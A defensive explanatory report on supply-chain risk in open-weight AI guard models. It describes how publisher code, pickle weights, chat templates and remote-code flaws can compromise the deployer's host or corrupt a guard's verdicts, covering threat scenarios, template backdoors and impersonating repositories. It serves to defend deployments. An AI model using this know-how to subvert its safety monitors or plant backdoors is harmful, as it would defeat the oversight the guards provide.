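# Supply-chain risk in open-weight guard models that run their publisher's code

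## What guard models are and how their publishers' code comes to run

A guard model is a machine-learning model that classifies text entering or leaving another AI system, so that the system can block, redact or flag it. Some guards also classify the actions an AI agent is about to take. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes most production deployments of large language models as having guards on both sides, one inspecting the request and another the response. Many of the best-known guards are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the model's parameters and run them. Examples include Meta's Llama Guard, the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard, Google's ShieldGemma and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard.

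The organisation that installs a guard (the deployer) usually gets it from a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face or ModelScope where a person or organisation (the publisher) posts models for others to use. Along with the model's numbers, some downloads include Python code that the publisher wrote and that the deployer must run for the model to work. Some models also need other software packages. A company that adds a guard for safety can therefore bring a stranger's code into its systems. Security specialists call this a supply-chain risk because the problem comes from something the deployer installed, even if the deployer's own software has no faults.

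### One request, two checks

A garden centre's chatbot might use Llama Guard 3 to check both customers' questions, such as how poisonous a certain pesticide is to dogs, and the chatbot's answers. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes the usual sequence for NeMo Guardrails, a library that sits between an application and its language model. The library checks the request, passes it to the main model if it looks harmless, and checks the answer before the customer sees it.

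For the first check, Llama Guard receives the question inside fixed instructions that list 14 categories of hazard, from violent crimes to the abuse of code interpreters. It then generates either "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the categories concerned. According to Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard*, the company's library for running different guards through one interface returns a fail if this output contains the word "unsafe" and a pass if it does not. The question about dogs passes. After the main model writes its answer, Llama Guard receives the question and answer together and judges the answer in light of the question.

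Usually that passes too. But Lenin and colleagues use pesticide toxicity as their example of a benign question whose answer can turn, several paragraphs in, into a route for making the chemical. A check on the question alone could not catch that.

Guards differ in what they return. According to Mozilla.ai's page on *WildGuard*, that model reports in one pass whether the request is harmful, whether the response is a refusal, and whether the response is harmful. HaloGuard 2.0 gives a probability of harm for every token (a word or fragment of a word) as the main model produces it, so an application can stop an answer before it is finished. Each guard supplies a signal, and the application's code determines how to respond. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* also includes checks on documents that a system retrieves and on the tools that an agent calls, though input and output checks remain the most common.

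### What a model repository holds

A model on a hub lives in a repository, a folder of files with a version history. A guard's repository will normally contain:

- the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training and make up nearly all of the download;
- a configuration file, a short text file with the type of model, the number of layers, the size of the vocabulary and so on;
- the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens;
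- often a chat template, which arranges a conversation into the exact sequence of tokens the model expects. Two models fine-tuned from the same base can expect different formats, as Hugging Face points out;
- sometimes Python files, the repository code.

The Python files have a legitimate purpose. Hugging Face's transformers library, which most people use to load open-weight models, already contains the code for hundreds of model designs, so a guard built on one of those needs no extra code. A new design may need its own code because, as Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, a configuration file cannot express a novel attention mechanism or an unusual preprocessing step. Without the publisher's code, every user would have to rebuild the design by hand. Repository code is therefore not in itself a sign of malice, although Siddiq, Romel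 and colleagues found it in only 1.74% of Hugging Face repositories.

Hugging Face's *Customizing models* gives a small example, an image classifier. One Python file defines the configuration, another defines the model, and an auto_map entry in the configuration file links the two to the library. The Python file that defines the model also imports timm, a separate package of image models, so anyone who loads the classifier must have timm installed.

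### What happens when a program loads a model

Most programs load a guard with a line or two of Python, by calling a function named from_pretrained. Hugging Face's *Loading models* and its reference pages describe what goes on behind that call:

1. The library downloads the configuration file. Unless the deployer asks for a particular version, it takes whatever currently stands on the repository's main branch.
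2. It reads the model type and looks for matching code of its own.
3. If the model relies on repository code, the library consults a switch called trust_remote_code. The switch is off by default, and the library should then refuse to run the publisher's files. With the switch on, it downloads the files and imports them, and Python executes a file in the course of importing it.
4. The library builds the model's skeleton, with random numbers where the weights belong.
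5. It loads the real weights. It prefers files in the safetensors format and otherwise falls back on older files that use pickle, Python's own format for saving objects.
6. The program loads the tokenizer and its chat template, and applies the template to the messages it sends to the model from then on.

The publisher's code has run by the third step, before the weights are in place. Someone who loads a guard on a laptop just to evaluate it has therefore taken the risk before the guard classifies any prompts. Siddiq and colleagues note that the code has the same privileges as any other Python process on the machine.

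Hugging Face's *Auto Classes* reserves the switch for "repositories you trust and in which you have read the code". The switch has no setting that would let code define a new layer but stop it from, say, opening a network connection. It also covers whatever the publisher uploads next, so Hugging Face advises users of custom models to load one fixed revision.

Investigators who find a publisher's Python file in a machine's cache cannot conclude from this alone that the file ran. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, found that transformers versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 downloaded one kind of repository file and saved it to disk before asking for consent. The library still asked before running the file.

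### Four channels

Repository code is the most direct of the four channels through which someone else's code or instructions reach the deployer, and the only one that trust_remote_code is meant to control.

Weight files can also carry code that runs. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes a pickle file as a stack of instructions that Python carries out in order when it opens the file. Those instructions can call other functions, so opening the file can amount to running a program. The safetensors format is meant to prevent this by storing only numbers and their descriptions, which leaves nothing to execute. How far a deployer can rely on the choice of format depends on the check of the weight files themselves.

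A guard may also have dependencies, which are other packages it needs to run, even if its own repository contains no Python. Each package is code from another publisher, comes from a package registry rather than the model hub, and often has dependencies of its own. For instance, Mozilla.ai's library leaves out Llama Guard 4 partly because that model handles images and needs two image-processing packages that the library does not otherwise install.

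The last channel, configuration files and chat templates, is the easiest to overlook because these files look like plain data. They do nothing until another program interprets them, and what they can do depends on that program. *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain* (2025) examined configuration files on Hugging Face and found entries that control which files a program reads or writes and which remote repository it fetches from. These entries have legitimate uses, but they can also direct a program to files or repositories it should not access.

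Chat templates are even closer to being programs, because they are written in a template language called Jinja2. In April 2026 CERT/CC published a warning about SGLang, a program for serving language models. SGLang's document-ranking function rendered templates without a sandbox, so a malicious template inside a model file could run code on the server. Sandboxed rendering would have prevented this. The project's maintainers had not responded to CERT/CC at the time, but Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists only versions before 0.5.11 as affected. A deployer who runs SGLang only for a guard may never call the document-ranking function.

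Configuration files have caused more trouble, and of a kind that undermines the switch. Between December 2025 and June 2026, four published flaws let a model repository run its code on machines where the user had left trust_remote_code off or had explicitly turned it off:

- vLLM, another widely used server program, followed the auto_map entry for one type of model regardless of the setting. NVD's *CVE-2025-66448*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, gives 0.11.1 as the version that fixed it.
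- Two other files in vLLM had the switch written into them as permanently on. According to OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026), in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, these survived two earlier rounds of repairs because they lay on different code paths. Version 0.18.0 fixed them.
- In transformers before version 5.3.0, a single field in the configuration file could make the library download and run outside code, as OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2289* records. Underhill (2026), in *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution*, credits researchers at Pluto with the discovery and mentions cloud credentials among the things it could expose.
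- In transformers 5.2.0, a repository could override the user's refusal for one type of model, LightGlue, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026).

These entries record flaws, not break-ins. Still, four flaws in about six months, in two of the most common ways of loading a model, is a poor record for a safety switch. Leaving the switch off remains the right default, but its protection depends on the version of the software that enforces it, so even a deployer who chose a guard without repository code has to keep that software up to date.

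### Why a guard's position raises the stakes

A translation model or an image classifier can come with the same files and flaws described so far. Guards differ in where they are placed within a system.

A guard model sits on the path of every conversation. LiteLLM is a popular gateway that routes requests to different AI providers, and its *Guardrails* documentation describes a setting that makes a guard run on every request, even when the user asks for a different guard or none. The guard receives whatever customers and employees type. Since version 1.103.0, the text it receives on one of LiteLLM's routes has also included the system prompt, which contains the deployer's standing instructions to the main model. LiteLLM lets deployers withhold system messages and the results of tool calls from some guards. This reduces what a bad guard could collect, but withholding tool results also prevents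 the guard from catching instructions that an outsider has injected into them. Tool results are one of the places where Lenin and colleagues warn that such instructions can appear.

A guard may also run in the same place as the API keys for model providers. A LiteLLM configuration file lists the guards next to the entries that tell the gateway where to find those keys. NeuralTrust's *LiteLLM*, a security vendor's guide, describes centralising the keys as part of the gateway's job. LiteLLM's *Custom Guardrail* shows that deployers can write their own guard as a Python file and mount it in the gateway. If that file loads an open-weight model in the same process, the publisher's code runs where the keys are.

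A deployer can instead run the guard on a separate server that holds no keys, or pay for a hosted guard. A hosted guard's code stays on the vendor's machines, but the deployer has to send its customers' text there. The deployer can keep that text on its own machines by using an open-weight guard, but then it runs the publisher's code on them.

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) illustrates how much can depend on a guard's verdict. Without a guard, the main model answered 349 of 520 harmful requests from a standard test set. When a guard called Jev checked the input, it stopped 517 of the 520 from reaching the model. Jev also blocked 24 harmless requests from another test set. If the guard had been lost without anyone noticing, the main model would have gone back to answering about two-thirds of the harmful requests. A main model that refused more on its own would depend less on its guard.

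### A compromised host and a verdict nobody can rely on

Two kinds of harm follow from this, and they call for different remedies.

One risk is a compromised host. Hostile code running on the deployer's machine can read any files, credentials and conversations it has access to, and may also be able to reach other machines. This is a familiar risk, and the usual defences are to run less third-party code and limit what it can access.

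The other is a verdict that the deployer can no longer rely on. The guard still returns well-formed answers, but it passes what it should block or blocks what it should pass. Hostile code on the host can cause this, but a change to the weights or the chat template can also cause it without any hostile code. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) showed on general language models that an altered template can change a model's behaviour without any change to the weights. The template can matter even more for a guard. The instructions around Llama Guard's input list the hazards it should look for, so anyone who can edit those instructions can edit the policy.

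Neither safetensors nor an isolated server protects against this second harm. Safetensors guarantees that a file contains only numbers, but doesn't check whether they are the right ones. Isolating the server protects the rest of the system from the guard, but the system still acts on what the guard returns.

Error handling does not help much either, because it responds to a guard that breaks, not to a corrupted one that answers "safe" in the proper format. When Mozilla.ai's library cannot find a verdict in WildGuard's output, it treats the content as unsafe. By default, LiteLLM's connection to a commercial guard lets traffic through when the guard fails, according to LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail*. A deployer should know which of these rules its own system follows.

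### How a bad copy reaches the deployer

Siddiq and colleagues present a threat model with three scenarios for how malicious code could get from an attacker to a user. They do not estimate how often each scenario occurs.

The first is a malicious copy. An attacker downloads a sound model, adds harmful code, and uploads the result under another account as an improved or compatible version. The attacker doesn't need to change the original repository. The attack works if a user picks the wrong repository and turns on trust_remote_code. Hubs hold thousands of legitimate copies that volunteers have compressed or converted for different hardware, so a copy is not suspicious in itself. An accuracy test would not expose a malicious copy whose weights are unchanged, because it can classify prompts exactly as well as the original.

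A hijacked account is harder for a careful user to spot. The attacker steals a trusted maintainer's password or access token and uploads altered files to the real repository. Its correct name, genuine verification badge and high download count make people more willing to let the code run. A deployer that has pinned an earlier revision keeps loading the earlier code, but one that takes the latest version may load the attacker's code the next time the guard restarts.

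In the remaining scenario, the publisher and the repository are both sound, but someone tampers with the files on their way to the user. This can happen at a mirror site, a package registry, a company's own proxy, or the cache where the deployer's machine keeps its downloads. The hub page doesn't reveal the tampering because the files there are unaltered. A poisoned cache can also outlast the original intrusion, since later loads will run the altered code without any network connection. Deployers can detect the tampering by comparing the files on the machine with a trusted record of what they should be.

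Siddiq and colleagues assume in all three cases that the user has allowed repository code. The flaws in vLLM and transformers show that on unpatched software this code can run without the user's permission. The same three routes can also deliver altered weights or an altered template, which need no permission. Siddiq and colleagues also consider publishers who mean no harm. A publisher with little security training may leave a password in the code, or have the code download another file without checking it, and an attacker can exploit that later.

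## Finding out what code a guard model runs and whether it can be avoided

A deployer can find most of what they need to know about a guard's code on the hub before downloading the model. The check covers the model's tags, file list and configuration file, the publisher's instructions, and the library versions those instructions specify. Even a guard from a well-known publisher needs this check, because one model in a family may run repository code while another does not.

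### Taking the inventory

The quickest sign is the `custom_code` tag, which Hugging Face shows on the page of a model that brings its own loading code. When Siddiq and colleagues collected such models for their study, they also counted any repository with a file named `tokenizer.py`, `__init__.py` or `hubconf.py`, or with a Python file whose name began with `modeling_`, `tokenization_` or `configuration_`. A deployer can check a single repository for the tag and these files in about a minute.

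A repository's file list may not show which Python code a model runs. Some Python files are examples or leftovers that no library loads. A model can also run Python from somebody else's repository, if the auto_map entry in its configuration file names a file there. For example, the configuration of a Salesforce model on Hugging Face points to two Python files in a repository owned by the data company Snowflake. Anyone who loads that model with trust_remote_code on runs Snowflake's code, so they need to review Snowflake's repository too.

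This arrangement can break a working system within hours. In *the nomic embedding model fails with error*, the user lbwavebo-uber reported that a Nomic model would no longer load, though another user had run it without trouble that afternoon. The error came from a file in a second Nomic repository. Nomic fixed the problem and apologised. It was an honest mistake, but someone who had hijacked the second repository could have delivered hostile code the same way. Pinning the main repository to one revision doesn't prevent this, because transformers has a separate setting, code_revision, for code stored in another repository.

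Next, a deployer should read the publisher's instructions, looking for the switch in the sample code, limits on library versions, extra packages, and anything that installs from a development branch instead of a normal release. The instructions can include steps the model doesn't need, so it is worth trying to load the guard with the switch set to False, using an up-to-date library on a machine that holds nothing valuable. If the guard loads and works, it doesn't need the publisher's code.

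When a guard is part of a larger product, the inventory has to cover every model the product loads. NVIDIA's jailbreak detector, for example, gets its classifier from one repository and a second model, which has its own Python files, from another.

### Qwen3Guard with and without repository code

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard comes in two forms, Gen and Stream, and only one of them needs the publisher's code. Each form comes in three sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

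The Gen models output their verdict as text, much as Llama Guard does. According to Mozilla.ai's *Qwen3Guard*, Mozilla.ai's library loads them as ordinary text-generating models, and transformers already has the code for that. The Stream models have classification heads, small extra layers that turn the model's internal state into a verdict on every token. The publisher supplies the code for those heads, so Qwen, the Alibaba team behind the models, tells users in the model card to turn on trust_remote_code.

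In return, the application can stop a bad answer partway through, as it can with HaloGuard 2.0. Many chatbots display an answer while the main model is still generating it, so a guard that waits for the finished text may flag something the customer has already read. Stream checks the customer's question once and then each token of the answer as it appears. It keeps a running state, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each token. A Gen model could only approximate this by checking the partial answer again and again as it grows.

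That advantage depends on the rest of the system. Stream requires tokens from Qwen3's tokenizer, so an application whose main model comes from another family has to convert the text and feed it in piece by piece. Mozilla.ai's *Qwen3Guard-Stream* describes a wrapper that accepts only a finished answer, checks it token by token and reports the worst severity. A deployer who uses Stream this way learns where the flagged passages are but cannot interrupt the answer, and still runs the publisher's code. Gen is the better choice in that case unless the deployer needs the positions of the flagged passages.

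Mozilla.ai lists test results for Gen but none for Stream, so it is hard to tell whether the two forms are equally accurate. Gen's F1 score, which combines how much harmful text a guard catches with how often its alarms are right, ranged from 0.76 to 0.97 out of 1 on four test sets. Gen wrongly flagged 12.8% of the harmless prompts in one set and 81.4% in another. A deployer choosing between the forms would have to test both on its own traffic.

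### What an old library costs

Stream's code also ties the deployer to an old version of transformers. Mozilla.ai's library accepts versions from 4.51 up to, but not including, 5, because version 5 removed functions that the publisher's code calls. Qwen's card recommends 4.55.0 or later, with no upper limit. Someone who follows the card today will normally get version 5, where, according to Mozilla.ai, the code won't work. The old version is also falling further behind. Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) dates version 5.22.0 to 29 October 2026, and its *Hugging Face Release Notes* (2026) lists a later patch that strengthens the sandbox for chat templates.

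Using an older version of transformers can leave known flaws unfixed. OSV lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected by the flaw that let a configuration file make transformers fetch and run outside code. That would include every version Stream accepts. *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code* (Tarre, 2026) gives a narrower range, from 4.56.0 to 5.2.x. If that range is right, the 4.55 releases don't have this flaw, and they also meet both Qwen's and Mozilla.ai's version requirements. They are still affected by the flaw CERT/CC reported in versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1, in which the library saved repository files to disk before asking for consent. A deployer committed to Stream should check whether Hugging Face has released fixes for version 4.

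This risk depends on what else the old library loads. To exploit the configuration flaw, an attacker has to get the victim to load a malicious repository, so an installation that loads only one reviewed copy of Stream offers little opportunity. But a Python environment normally holds a single version of transformers, so any other model that shares the environment with Stream must also use the old version. A component that requires version 5 cannot run in that environment.

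Publishers can avoid this by maintaining their code. A commit history collected by Palo Alto Networks shows that NVIDIA updated one of its model repositories in February 2026 to work with transformers 4.44 through 5.0 and later. An update like that gives the deployer new code to review.

According to Qwen's card, Stream can also run through the SGLang server. The sample code for this doesn't set the switch, presumably because the server itself contains the model's design. However, Qwen tells users to install SGLang from a special branch of its source code. The branch only receives the main project's security fixes when somebody merges them, so this route has a maintenance problem of its own. The card lists vLLM support as still in progress.

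### PIGuard, RavenGuard and SingGuard

PIGuard is a classifier that detects prompt injection, meaning text that tries to make a model follow an outsider's instructions. Its repository, published by the account leolee99, contains 738 MB of weights in safetensors format and a 973-byte model file, `modeling_piguard.py`, which anyone who knows Python can read in a few minutes. The repository also holds several short scripts, such as `load_model.py` and `save_model.py`, and a `__pycache__` folder, where Python usually keeps compiled copies of source files. Compiled files are hard to review and Python can recreate them from the source, so a deployer that makes its own copy of the repository should leave that folder out.

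The page for netis-ai's *RavenGuard-gen*, a multilingual guard, also carries the custom_code tag. Its sample code for transformers turns the switch on, but its vLLM and SGLang commands leave it out. If the model needs its own code on those servers, an up-to-date server should refuse to load it without the switch. A busy engineer may then look up the error and add the switch without reading the code. The page also suggests a command for running SGLang in a container that passes in the user's Hugging Face access token, which repository code in the container could read.

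inclusionAI's sample code for *SingGuard* turns on `trust_remote_code` twice, once for the component that prepares the input and once for the model, but the model doesn't appear to need it. Its page has no `custom_code` tag and labels the model as Qwen3-VL, a standard design. inclusionAI also tells users whose library is too old to upgrade to a version that supports Qwen3-VL.

The setting that lets a repository's code run is harmless while the repository contains no code, but it also covers code uploaded later. A deployer should delete the setting from the sample code and see whether the guard still loads. The sample on the SingGuard-8b page gives the repository's name as Sing-Guard-8b. Both names fall under inclusionAI's account, so a stranger couldn't simply register the other one, but the deployer should record which repository its program loads.

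### How common repository code is and what it contains

Siddiq and colleagues carried out the first large study of custom repository code across several hubs. They found such code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories (1.74%). The share was higher on two smaller hubs, OpenCSG (3.20%) and ModelScope (4.65%). PyTorch Hub and OpenMMLab had only 42 repositories between them, and all of them relied on custom code.

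The percentage is small, but the number of custom-code repositories has grown fast. In late 2022, users created a few dozen a month on Hugging Face. In April 2025 they created 4,898, a peak. Siddiq and colleagues link it to the release of Llama 4 and Qwen3 that month and the many adapted copies that followed. The study doesn't count guards separately, but 64.4% of the custom-code models on Hugging Face are for text generation.

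The researchers then worked out which Python files could run during loading. They started from the files that a library imports first and traced which other files and functions those call. Slightly more than half of the Python files (67,009 of 128,487) could run at load time. This method may miss imports that a program chooses while it is running, so Siddiq and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound.

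They put those files through four analysis tools. The results for Hugging Face were:

| Tool | What it looks for | Repositories with a finding | Most common finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Risky habits in Python code | 2,824 (7.70%) | Use of assert statements (78% of findings) |
| Semgrep | Patterns linked to known weaknesses | 1,691 (4.60%) | Unsafe loading of saved objects (65% of classified weaknesses) |
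| CodeQL | Weaknesses in how data moves through a program | 1,894 (5.16%) | Comparisons that might leak a secret through their timing (98% of alerts) |
| YARA | Signatures of malware and of particular file types | 2,562 (6.98%) | The signature of a 3D graphics format (83% of matches) |

These figures may overstate the security risk. An assert statement stops a program when some condition fails, and is rarely a security problem. Bandit also reported 10,097 possible hard-coded passwords, but its rule looks for variables with names like "token". In a language model's code, a token is usually a piece of text, so many of these may be false alarms. CodeQL's alerts about secrets could have the same cause. Siddiq and colleagues conclude that most repositories show weak defensive coding, but this doesn't fit their own result that Bandit flagged nothing in over 90% of the Hugging Face repositories.

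Some of the rarer findings deserve more attention. Semgrep found 517 cases in which code might execute a piece of text as a program. Bandit found 3,803 cases in which repository code downloads something else from Hugging Face without pinning it to a specific version. A deployer who reviews and pins a file containing such code could still run something new the next week, because that file downloads the latest version of another.

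The study found no clear malware. Apart from the 3D graphics signature, many of the YARA matches were for code or data that mentions virtual machines. Malware sometimes checks for a virtual machine to avoid researchers, but ordinary software does this too. The paper's conclusion calls these matches malicious code, but the evidence supports its results section, which calls them indicators that don't confirm malicious behaviour.

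Siddiq and colleagues also ran ClamAV, PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit, four tools that inspect uploads and model files. None reported anything in the code that runs at load time. These tools mainly examine saved model files and not the Python beside them, so a clean scan result on a guard's page is weak evidence that its repository code is safe.

### What developers misunderstand about the switch

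Siddiq and colleagues read 612 discussions, mostly on GitHub, to learn how developers think about trust_remote_code. Many users believed the switch only lets the library read a model's metadata, so they would have had no reason to read the code before running it.

Others thought that pinning a revision also turned the switch on, or the reverse. The two settings are independent. Pinning sets which version of the code the library fetches, and the switch controls whether that code may run. A deployer who has to run repository code needs to set both. Some developers also wrongly assumed that the switch works the same way for every model and library.

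The hubs do little to correct these beliefs. As of October 2025, Hugging Face displayed warnings about repository code, but the sample code on model pages did not include them. ModelScope warned users only after the download. None of the five hubs ran custom model code in a sandbox during loading.

Many developers understood the risk and wanted to avoid it. Some copied repositories and edited the files, or changed the library itself, to get a model to load without the switch. Siddiq and colleagues warn that these workarounds create their own maintenance problems and security doubts. Other developers asked the library's maintainers to add the model's design to the library, which would help most.

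### When the switch fails

Besides the four flaws described earlier, at least two more let vLLM or transformers run repository code without the user's consent. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2010* describes one in which the vLLM server could run a repository's code at startup even with the switch off. It affected vLLM from version 0.10.1 until the fix in 0.14.0.

vLLM has therefore needed three separate repairs for the same kind of failure. According to OSV, the first covered the loading of configuration files and the second a broader problem at startup, and both missed the two model files fixed in 0.18.0. The user sets the switch once, but every function that might load code has to pass the setting along. A single function that ignores it is enough to defeat it.

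Reading the guard's own repository would not always have revealed the danger. According to GitLab's *Advisory Database* (2025), a public list of software flaws, an attacker using the first vLLM flaw could publish a harmless-looking repository whose configuration pointed to code in a different repository.

The sixth flaw concerns copies that a deployer has already downloaded. Transformers lets a repository supply its own text-generation routine. The library required the user's consent before running that routine from a repository on the hub, but not from a local folder. Hugging Face's *Require trust_remote_code to run a local-directory custom_generate* fixed this in June 2026. This flaw was narrower than the others because the program had to request the custom routine by name. It still matters because downloading a repository to inspect it is good practice, and downloading the code does not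 make it safer to run.

A deployer needs vLLM 0.18.0 or later and a version of transformers later than 5.8.1 to get the fixes whose version numbers are known. More flaws of this kind are likely, given how often the same mistake has returned. Loading the guard from a local copy with no Python files or auto_map entries, on a machine that cannot reach the hub, is safer. There is then no publisher's code to run, even if the library ignores the switch.

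### Hugging Face removes scripts from its datasets library

Hugging Face went further with its datasets library, which many teams use to download test sets for their guards. The library once let publishers include a Python script that ran when someone loaded their dataset. According to trackr.live's *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume*, Hugging Face first put these scripts behind a trust_remote_code setting, then removed support for them in version 4.0.0, in July 2025. Earlier research had found nine malicious loading scripts among more than 176,000 datasets.

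Removing support for dataset scripts protects users better than asking for consent to run them, since a later bug can't turn a missing feature back on. Hugging Face could do this for datasets because most of them are tables, which a plain data format such as Parquet can hold. New model designs often need their own code, so Hugging Face couldn't drop repository code for models without excluding some of them. A team that keeps an old version of the datasets library to load an old test set also keeps the ability to run dataset scripts.

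The removal only covered the library that users install, and Hugging Face appears to have still been running something similar on its own systems. In July 2026, it disclosed that a malicious dataset had run code on one of its processing machines through a remote-code loader and a flaw in how the system handled a dataset's configuration. The intruder then collected credentials and reached several internal systems. Hugging Face reported no sign of tampering with public models. As trackr.live points out, this account comes from Hugging Face alone.

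### Ways to avoid the publisher's code

Switching to another variant is usually the easiest solution. A deployer that checks only finished answers can use Qwen3Guard-Gen instead of Qwen3Guard-Stream and lose little. A deployer that must stop answers while they are being generated would have to look for a different guard.

Native support in the library is better still, because the deployer keeps the same model and Hugging Face maintains the code with the rest of transformers. But it can take years to arrive. Hugging Face's *NomicBERT* dates the release of that text-embedding design to February 2024 and its addition to transformers to April 2026. Nomic tells users of one of its models that from transformers 5.5.0 onwards they no longer need the switch. This only helps people who can move to version 5. They also need to remove the switch from their programs, because the library may go on using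 the publisher's files while it stays on.

Converting the model to ONNX also avoids Python. ONNX is a file format that describes a model as a series of standard mathematical operations, which a separate program, the runtime, carries out. SecuPi converted a 300-million-parameter guard to ONNX, as *G2-Guard (ONNX)*, so that a Java service could run it without PyTorch, the Python library that most models use. The deployer still needs code to prepare the text and interpret the model's numerical output. The converted guard may also differ slightly from the original, so the deployer should compare their verdicts on the same prompts. If a third party did the conversion, the deployer must trust that party too.

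If none of these works, the deployer can review the code and keep a pinned copy. The deployer reads every Python file that runs at load time, including files in other repositories, and checks what each one imports and downloads. It then stores the approved files on its own systems and loads the guard only from there. The switch usually has to stay on, since transformers also requires it for custom code in a local folder.

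The effort of reviewing the code varies widely. PIGuard's model file is 973 bytes. The main file for the Snowflake model that NVIDIA's detector uses is 52.6 kB, more than fifty times as large, according to Snowflake's file list. Every update needs another review, and a reviewer can miss something. Reviewing the code makes most sense for a short file that rarely changes, ideally with the guard running as a separate service.

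### NVIDIA's jailbreak detector

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails removes one source of risk but leaves another in place. Its jailbreak detector checks for prompts meant to make a model break its safety rules. An embedding model from Snowflake turns each prompt into a list of numbers, and a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, uses those numbers to classify the prompt as a jailbreak or not.

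The random forest used to come as a pickle file, which can run code when opened. In March 2026 a developer proposed a change to NeMo Guardrails that would replace it with an ONNX file. The change would also drop scikit-learn, which had been needed to run the forest, and raise the minimum version of transformers to 5.3.0. That version fixed the configuration flaw, but requiring it means the detector cannot share an environment with Qwen3Guard-Stream.

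Under the proposal, the first stage still ran the publisher's code because the embedding model loaded with trust_remote_code on. The change also turned that setting on for the model's tokenizer, which had loaded without it before. The new code downloaded whatever version of the ONNX file was current, without comparing it to a known hash.

NVIDIA lists the change in version 0.22.0, from May 2026, and its documentation page *nemoguardrails.library.jailbreak_detection.model_based.checks* gives `snowflake.onnx` as the file that the detector loads. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* had reached version 0.24.1 by November. Current versions therefore no longer open the pickle file, but versions before 0.22.0 do, so deployers still running one should upgrade.

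NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* still describes a random forest that works on Snowflake's embeddings, but doesn't mention how the library loads the embedding model. A deployer can find out by searching for `trust_remote_code` in the detector's `models.py` file in the installed version of NeMo Guardrails. Until that search shows otherwise, it is safest to assume that the detector runs Snowflake's code.

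There may already be two ways to avoid the custom code. Transformers now supports the NomicBERT design that Snowflake's model uses, and Snowflake offers the model's weights in ONNX format, in a full 548 MB version and several smaller ones. Either option might not be a direct replacement, because NVIDIA trained the random forest on the original model's output, and small differences in that output could change some verdicts. Anyone who switches should run a few thousand old prompts through both versions and look at every disagreement.

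A deployer could also replace the embedding model with the simpler checks in the same library, though the guard would be weaker. These checks measure how predictable a prompt is using GPT-2, an older model that transformers supports without repository code. In NVIDIA's tests, one check caught 31% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 7% of other prompts. Another caught 49 of 50 attacks that add strings of odd-looking text to a prompt, with almost no false alarms, but it is designed only for that kind of attack. Both are meant for English and make many more mistakes on other languages and on computer code.

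NVIDIA's *NemoGuard-JailbreakDetect / snowflake.onnx* gives a SHA-256 hash for the 43.9 MB ONNX file. A deployer can download the file once, check it against the hash, and keep that copy. The check will reveal a later change or a damaged download, but not a bad file uploaded through NVIDIA's own account, because the hub would then show that file's hash.

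## Checking who published the repository

A deployer can learn what a guard's files currently do by reading them, but also needs to know who controls the repository, because that party can replace the files later. This applies even to a guard without repository code, since the publisher can alter the weights or the chat template. Leaving trust_remote_code off doesn't fully prevent repository code from running either, because flaws have let it run despite that setting.

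Hosting on a well-known hub is not evidence of a publisher's good faith, because anyone can open an account. In December 2026, attackers were promoting fake game cheats through 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces (pages that host small apps) and 1,559 GitHub repositories, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026). One installer contained a program that steals data from Windows computers.

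### Starting from the publisher's own site

A model's name on Hugging Face has two parts, the account and the model, as in `openai/privacy-filter`. Only one account can hold a given name at a time, so the first part identifies who controls the repository. But an account with a company's name may not belong to that company. In 2024 the security company Protect AI found accounts impersonating Visa, SpaceX, Hyatt, Ericsson and others, several of which hosted malicious code. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes two of them. One, `facebook-llama`, imitated Meta's real account, `meta-llama`, and its Python files contacted an outside website when someone loaded the model with `trust_remote_code` on. The other used the name of the retailer Alshaya Group for a model that would send out the user's environment variables, which often contain API keys.

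Many engineers would find `facebook-llama` as plausible as `meta-llama`, so the name alone is a poor check. It is better to start from a page the publisher controls, such as the announcement on its website, and follow the link from there to the hub. OpenAI announced its Privacy Filter model on its own site, with links to Hugging Face and GitHub. An attacker would have to break into that site to fake those links. A link from a model card to OpenAI's site is not evidence, since anyone can add one. For a guard from a university group, the paper or the researchers' own pages can be the starting point. Search results are not a safe starting point because they may list a fake repository first.

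Hugging Face also gives a verified badge to organisations that complete its verification process. A badge on the expected account is good supporting evidence, but its absence means little for a small publisher. A researcher who posts a guard from a personal account, as leolee99 does with PIGuard, may never have gone through a process designed for organisations. Protect AI pointed out that people easily overlook a missing badge, and that a program downloading a model could not then check whether the publisher was verified. Someone therefore has to check the page for a badge before the model's name goes into the deployer's code.

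Even if a repository is on the right account, the publisher may not have written every file in it. OpenAI's repository has five contributors, and Hugging Face labels one of them as a member of its own staff. Outside contributions are normal, but the publisher may only have approved them.

### The fake Privacy Filter

OpenAI released Privacy Filter in April 2026. The model finds eight categories of personal information in text, from names and addresses to passwords and API keys, so that an application can mask it. It is small enough for a company to run on its own machines, so unmasked text doesn't have to go to an outside service.

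On 7 May HiddenLayer, a company that sells security for AI systems, found a repository, `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`, that impersonated OpenAI's. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) gives the full account. The attackers had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including the link to the real documentation, but changed the instructions so that users would download the whole repository and run a bundled file, `start.bat` on Windows or `loader.py` on Linux and macOS.

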